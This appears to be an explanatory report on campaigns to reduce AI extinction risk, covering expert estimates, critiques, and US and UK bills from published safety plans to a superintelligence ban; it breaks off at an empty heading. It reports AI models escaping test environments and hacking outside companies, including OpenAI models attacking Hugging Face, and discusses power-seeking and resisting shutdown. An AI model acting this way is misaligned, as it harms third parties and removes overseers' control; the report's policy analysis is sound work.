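# Advocacy to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI: which actions could work within a few years

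## The risk, the deadline and the people who campaign on it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI systems cause the death of all humans. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. For about two decades, the subject was studied mostly by academics. In the 2020s it also became a political cause, with lobbyists, volunteers, donors and bills in the United States Congress.

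The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work. Developers hope to reach it by improving their frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Campaigners disagree about the remedy. Some want a ban on superintelligence, some want a pause in frontier development until developers meet set conditions, and some want pacing, which would slow the work without stopping it. Others want ordinary regulation. Some experts doubt that the danger is large enough to justify any of these measures.

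### Why AI might kill everyone

The argument starts with the fact that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. Nobody can yet guarantee what such systems would aim at. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing a goal into it, and a reward is only a stand-in for what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), disputes the argument as a whole but gives good small examples of this problem. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began hoarding keys and ignoring the chests.

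The same fault could matter a great deal in a far more capable system. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system whose goal was slightly wrong might seek them at people's expense and resist correction, even without any hostility towards people. Harm could also come more slowly, if people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described this slower process to the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

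Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to human extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this last step needs its own argument. Because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some adapt after disasters, a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Those who make the case often point to biology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, spoke of "very nasty viruses" in a BBC interview that the International Business Times covered in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

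Competition discourages AI companies from taking the obvious precaution of going slowly. A company that slows down bears all the disadvantages itself, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, described developers who fear the technology but also fear that another company or country might overtake them if they slow down.

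### Why some expect the decision to come soon

The short deadline rests on the expectation that AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Coxon put the danger point as early as 2027 or 2028, according to a Common Dreams opinion piece from the same month. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

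Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade. He added that the risk from today's models is low. The concern is about their successors, and it is unclear how soon those will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes three plausible courses up to 2030: progress could slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

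If the early dates are right, campaigners have very little time for legislation. A law that took two years to pass and another year to enforce could take effect too late. In September 2026, House leaders sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, and Common Dreams expected no serious work on AI bills before January 2027.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 did much to make the danger seem close. Its models had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later argued that a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's models, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might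 take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

### What the estimates measure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

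Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

The threshold for "catastrophic" here is far below extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy. A million people is about one in 8,300 of those now alive. Covid-19 passed that threshold many times over, killing about one in 500, according to a World Health Organization figure that Bliss cites in *Existential Advocacy* (2024). The internet takeover that Amodei fears would also qualify, even if nobody died.

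The panel may also have been biased towards alarm. Some members nominated themselves, and every member rated only the fields they knew, which people tend to worry about most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn against combining the 18 figures to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

Estimates fall sharply as the question gets closer to extinction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its respondents included superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The results appeared in a *Bloomberg* article republished by Insider.gr. For extinction itself, the usual reference is a tournament the institute ran in 2022. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*,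 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use its results to show that informed people differ widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no end date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports its averages.

| Outcome | Who answered | By when | Estimate | Reported by |
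|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | Delphi panel | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | AI experts | 2030 | 0.3% (median) | Insider.gr |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.1% (median) | Insider.gr |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | AI experts | 2100 | 5% (median) | Insider.gr |
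| Extinction | AI experts | 2100 | 3% (median) | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI researchers | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |

The wording does not explain the whole gap, because different people answered each question. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gives at least 10% to a far worse outcome in less than half the time. Individual answers vary even more than these averages suggest. In the 2023 survey they ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

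### The doubts

Thorstad criticises the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, including power, because those things help with nearly everything. He separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that an agent will therefore pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts the first. But he writes that money would also help him with many of his goals, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. The extinction argument depends on the third claim, and he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

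Thorstad also responds to a result that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simple model of choice, keeping options open is the best policy under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. Being switched off closes every option, so most agents with shuffled rewards would avoid it. Thorstad objects that training does not shuffle values at random, so counting possible values reveals little about the agent that developers end up with. He imagines designers replacing the off state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep. The same theorem would then imply that most of the agents should enter the network and stay there. If an agent is clever enough to see through that trick, counting possible values does not predict its behaviour.

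This is a serious gap in the argument. Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that language models understand instructions too well to go badly wrong. He cites, among other evidence, a conversation in which GPT-4o declined, for good moral reasons, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. What a model writes in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them on their test, which looks much like the behaviour of the agent with the bucket on its head. But they were nowhere near trying to disempower humanity, so the attack doesn't refute his main objection.

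Other critics focus on how hard it would be to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argued this in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. He and his colleagues judged extinction possible but extremely hard to bring about, and thought a pandemic a more likely route than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Even the pandemic route has obstacles. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that building a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and timing, and that one misplaced step ruins it. These objections are strongest against systems near today's level and harder to apply to a superintelligence, since nobody knows what one could do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now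 Institute objects to that vagueness, and told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to expressing the risk as a percentage. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a personal record of good forecasts. Human extinction has no similar past events, and no theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop. A good record on elections or wars does not carry over to extinction, and it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely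 to join the field.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered them in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities at least let others check who keeps getting AI progress right. Such checks help with forecasts of near-term steps but hardly at all with forecasts of extinction. The criticism makes any exact figure hard to defend, whether 10% or 0.1%, but it gives no reason to treat the risk as zero. Hinton seems to accept both points. He called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

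More facts about today's systems may not settle the dispute over existential risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a long-running technology podcast. On existential risk, the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. They disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Governments therefore have to choose before the evidence is available, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed.

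### The advocates

Existential safety advocacy is organised effort to get governments, companies or the public to act against existential risk. Bliss, a law professor, studied people he called "existential advocates". He spent time inside one of their organisations, the Legal Priorities Project, and interviewed 53 people. The movement he describes grew out of research at Oxford, produced dozens of nonprofits and had only recently entered law and politics. Its members had trouble getting attention. One said lawmakers would ask how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Critics accused the movement of drawing attention away from injustices that people suffer now.

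Advocacy often shares offices and funders with technical research, which looks for ways to make AI systems controllable, and policy research, which works out which rules would help. Advocates instead try to get someone to act on the results. The Center for AI Safety, for example, does research and also published the 2023 open statement on extinction risk from AI.

Research nonprofits and university centres supply analysis, while campaign groups brief lawmakers, run advertisements or organise volunteers and protests. Grantmakers such as the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) fund much of the work. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute study the risk without campaigning on it. AI companies employ many safety researchers, some of whom have begun to publicly criticise how fast their employers are developing AI.

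In the United States, an organisation's legal form limits what it can do with its money. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections.

Campaigning lowers the risk only if it leads to a measure that is adopted and enforced, meaning a rule or practice that would itself reduce the danger, such as a ban or a duty to let outsiders audit a model. In the Delphi panel's second set of answers, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to suppose that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The lower figure assumes that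 those efforts are under way, and a newly introduced bill, such as the one to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does not yet restrict developers.

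## The measures that campaigns ask for and how each would lower the risk

Nearly all the measures that campaigners ask for apply to the few companies that build frontier models. The mildest require a company to publish its safety plans. Stronger ones require outside audits, or let the government block a release or limit how fast models improve. The strongest would halt frontier development and ban superintelligence. By early December 2026, a few American states had enacted the mildest kind, and the stronger measures existed only as bills, drafts or voluntary arrangements.

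### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both came after a fight over an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the newer bills emphasize liability less and transparency more. The two laws require large developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's hostility to state rules.

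These laws mainly guard against carelessness. A company that has publicly promised to run certain tests will find it harder to skip them when a rival is close behind, and an incident report can warn other developers about a fault before it appears in their own models.

But the company writes its own plan, and neither law requires it to get permission before training or releasing a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one plan for the law and follow another.

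The definitions also leave gaps. Under both state laws, deaths or damage count as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The gradual handover of decisions to AI that Krueger describes would probably not qualify. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, a case the first federal draft left out.

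### Independent audits

Audits are meant to give someone outside a company the job of checking whether it follows its published plan, which nobody does now. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months and open their records, staff and systems to inspection. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

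The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, a threshold far below extinction. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or actions the model took without meaningful human oversight.

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the safety core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presented it as a national framework based on risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" limits that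 power a good deal. Officials could stop a model visibly about to cause harm, but the argument for extinction risk is largely about systems that might give no such warning.

In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the midterm elections Trahan reworked the bill without him. The changes included wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By December 4 the revised bill was public and Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not put his name to it.

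*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that even the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed a weak plan perfectly. Companies would also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends the approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers would keep up if they were accountable for results. That depends on the government being willing to revoke a careless verifier's licence.

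Six months is also a long gap between audits in this industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. All four could have come out between two audits.

Audits may begin without legislation from Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House task force on AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

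### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, which independent organisations would first evaluate. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

Approval before release mainly blocks misuse. If a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, officials would have a chance to block its release. Requiring approval also deals with the competitive pressure on careful companies, because when every developer has to wait, those that test properly no longer fall behind competitors by doing so. In October Schiff said that "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem made voluntary safeguards insufficient (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

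Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it would be a smaller change than it sounds. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The same month, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

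Two narrower bills deal with systems that are already misbehaving. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep a working way to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Both would help with a failure like the Hugging Face attack, provided the developer noticed in time and the system had not already copied itself elsewhere.

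### Government evaluators, liability and limits on growth

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) would reach further inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19. The draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, but they have not formally introduced the bill.

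The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before its release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill that would regulate frontier AI without banning any of it.

The draft is also the first to address the speed of development directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, could make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, presumably including computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. That would block recursive self-improvement, which worries campaigners most.

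The liability part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This gives a company a financial reason to prevent small disasters. It cannot deter extinction in the same way, because no one would be left to sue. Liability therefore helps only if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent extinction. A workable liability standard is also difficult to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that an earlier blueprint for frontier AI rules stated liability as a single principle and left others to write the standard. One choice is whether victims must show that the company was careless. Amodei thinks they should, and that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued.

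The draft bill's worst problem is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, and Coxon puts the danger point in 2027 or 2028.

### A pause and a ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and superintelligence would remain permanently illegal (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,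 2026).

The department would watch frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would require them to dissolve, give up their charters and stop doing business permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

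A ban is the most direct of these measures, because if nobody builds superintelligence, it does not matter whether researchers have learned to control it. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions no waiting period before the pause, so the pause could also take effect sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act.

In Britain, Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced a bill on September 8 with support from several parties. Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to push for an international ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban and has shared its own draft with congressional offices in Washington. More than 70 British parliamentarians urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. They need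 his support because a bill from an individual member rarely becomes law unless the government makes time for it.

The American bill was always unlikely to pass, and the midterm elections improved its chances only somewhat. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by the count of Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Even if every Democrat agreed, a safety bill would need four Republican senators to pass and eleven to survive a veto. The SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor is in the House.

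### Defining a system that does not exist yet

A ban has to define in advance what companies may not build. The sponsors' early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might have outlawed models already on sale. The bill as introduced had a narrower definition, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes as "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A second part of the definition covers any AI that "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government".

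The first part leaves a regulator to decide which domains to count and whether to compare the model with an average person or the best expert. The second part is harder to apply because the only conclusive test would be the disaster itself, so officials would have to guess from smaller tests what a model could do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet do this reliably. They were criticising plans to approve models case by case, but anyone enforcing a ban would have the same problem.

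Miotti defines superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that no human can control. This definition usefully excludes ordinary AI, but people may discover that a system is uncontrollable only after they have lost control of it.

The practical solution to this problem is to regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence. The pause would stop all advanced development, so officials would not have to judge which models to forbid. Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which a regulator could at least look for inside a company. But recursive self-improvement is also hard to define. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems, and a company could keep a few people in the process to approve whatever the models propose. Any workable ban would therefore depend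 on limits set well short of superintelligence, and people would still disagree about how far short those limits should be.

### Models that stay inside the company

The MONITOR Act's licence applies only when a developer releases a model, so it does not cover models that the developer keeps for itself. A developer could use its strongest model to design the next one, then use that to design another, without releasing any of them.

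The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so approval before release would not have prevented it. Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into real organisations' systems. MeriTalk reported that one of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup. Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, comes earlier than approval before release, but a model can escape during the test itself. Preventing that requires rules for how companies train and test their models, and someone on site to check that they follow those rules.

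Amodei now accepts most of this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants regulators to be able to block either step. But in October his company had proposed a much weaker bill to Congress. CNA reported that under that draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The draft expressly barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's internal use.

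### Who would do the checking

Most of these bills rely on CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and which Congress has never formally authorised. The June draft would have authorised it and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. More generally, the Institute for Security and Technology said that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release, which depends on its staff and tools.

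The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would pass much of the work to private verification organisations. The government would not need to hire hundreds of specialists, but a new industry of assessors would have to be built first. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that government testing might be both faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to inspect. The SAFE AI Act would use government testing.

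The harm an overstretched agency does depends on the law it enforces. If the law requires audits, development continues while the auditors catch up. If it requires a licence, companies press officials to hurry, and the officials have to delay useful products or approve models they have barely examined. Under a pause, development stays stopped until the new department is ready. A pause is safer if the extinction argument is right, but every bureaucratic delay then makes everyone who would have benefited from the technology wait longer.

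### Federal law against state law

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It is the clearest way for a safety bill to backfire, because a weak federal law could override stronger state laws.

Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a large budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under the Great American AI Act, proposed later, developers would accept audits in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating how companies build models. States could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

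In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revision overrides only weaker state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also leave states free to go further, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three leading regulatory bills now overrides stronger state law.

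Supporters of preemption fear fifty conflicting sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft, said such a patchwork would make America fall behind China. The concern is reasonable for small companies with customers in every state, but less convincing for frontier safety rules, which apply to a few very rich developers. State laws also matter more when federal action is uncertain. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

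### Pacing or prohibition

People who take the risk seriously disagree mainly about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it could be. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes this work could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable.

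His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, then companies and governments in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and finally they would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. At the end of November he turned this into principles for a law. Under one of them, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he has not proposed any thresholds. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

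Miotti replies that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He argues that companies that build it two years later will still have built something nobody can control, so governments have to forbid it everywhere while other AI development continues. Sanders compares the industry to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

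The two sides disagree about whether extra time can make AI safe. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Miotti sees no safe way to build it. Even a short delay would still have some value, since it would give Miotti's own campaign more time to win a ban. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei does not really explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. If a year or two of research does not solve the problem, pacing will only have delayed the danger.

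The proposed waiting period is also short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Even with a 90-day wait after each model, a company that could train new models almost instantly would produce four generations a year. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the length set in law.

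In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The first reason applies to one country stopping alone but not to a pause that includes China, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause.

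Others distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning. Bullock likes the November essay but does not expect Anthropic to act on it, because the only federal bill the company had promoted was the weak October draft. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his main priorities.

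The choice is less stark in the bills than in the essays. The Sanders-Casar bill would let advanced development resume under federal approval once the rules were ready, and CAISI could use its powers under the SAFE AI Act to set the permitted rate of growth close to zero. A campaigner who wanted a ban could reasonably support the SAFE AI Act as a start, unless passing it made Congress think the job was done. Westover and Sheffield have a similar fear, that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

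### The case against both

Some people oppose both pacing and prohibition because they would delay or prevent AI's benefits. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that lawmakers are losing sight of enormous possible gains. Amodei shares this concern, as he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would mean many preventable deaths. This gives less reason to oppose a ban if medicine could make most of this progress without superintelligence, using the weaker systems that Miotti would allow.

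Some critics worry about who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Trump makes nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. The magazine Reason attacks an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a model before deploying it. According to the magazine, the department could then nationalise technology it judged too dangerous. Requiring a judge's approval, as in Anthropic's October draft, would restrain officials but also slow them down in an emergency.

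The objection with the most support in Washington concerns China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. A slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China slowed as well. Amodei wants to hold China back with tighter controls on chips, and he supports several bills that would do this. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and block remote access to them. Miotti answers that superintelligence would threaten every country regardless of who built it, so winning the race would protect nobody. If he is right, the objection is a reason to seek an international ban rather than to go faster. But if superintelligence is controllable, a country that stopped alone could lose a great deal.

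| Measure | Route to catastrophe it blocks | Time to effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Carelessness that outsiders cannot see | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | Companies write their own plans |
| Independent audits (FRONTIER Act) | Companies ignoring their own plans | After Congress passes it and auditors get licences | No binding federal safety standards |
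| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Misuse of a publicly available model | After Congress passes it and the regulator is ready | Does not cover models kept inside the company |
| Government evaluators, liability and growth limits (SAFE AI Act) | Loss of control inside a company, runaway self-improvement | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest 18 months later | May come too late |
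| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | Models building their successors before people have studied them | Needs a law; Anthropic applies 14 days voluntarily | Still allows rapid acceleration |
| Pause (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Further frontier development in the United States | After Congress passes it, until the new department has rules | Development can continue abroad |
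| Ban on superintelligence (the same act, Sobel's UK bill) | Loss of control to a superintelligence | After either legislature passes it, then permanent | No reliable test for the forbidden system |

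## Briefing lawmakers directly

Legislators have to pass any of these laws, and the simplest way to win them over is to talk to them. ControlAI, Miotti's nonprofit, has turned this into a routine that new staff can learn. It began writing to British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement on the danger of superintelligence, but neither Britain nor the United States has adopted the ban it wants.

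### From first email to bill

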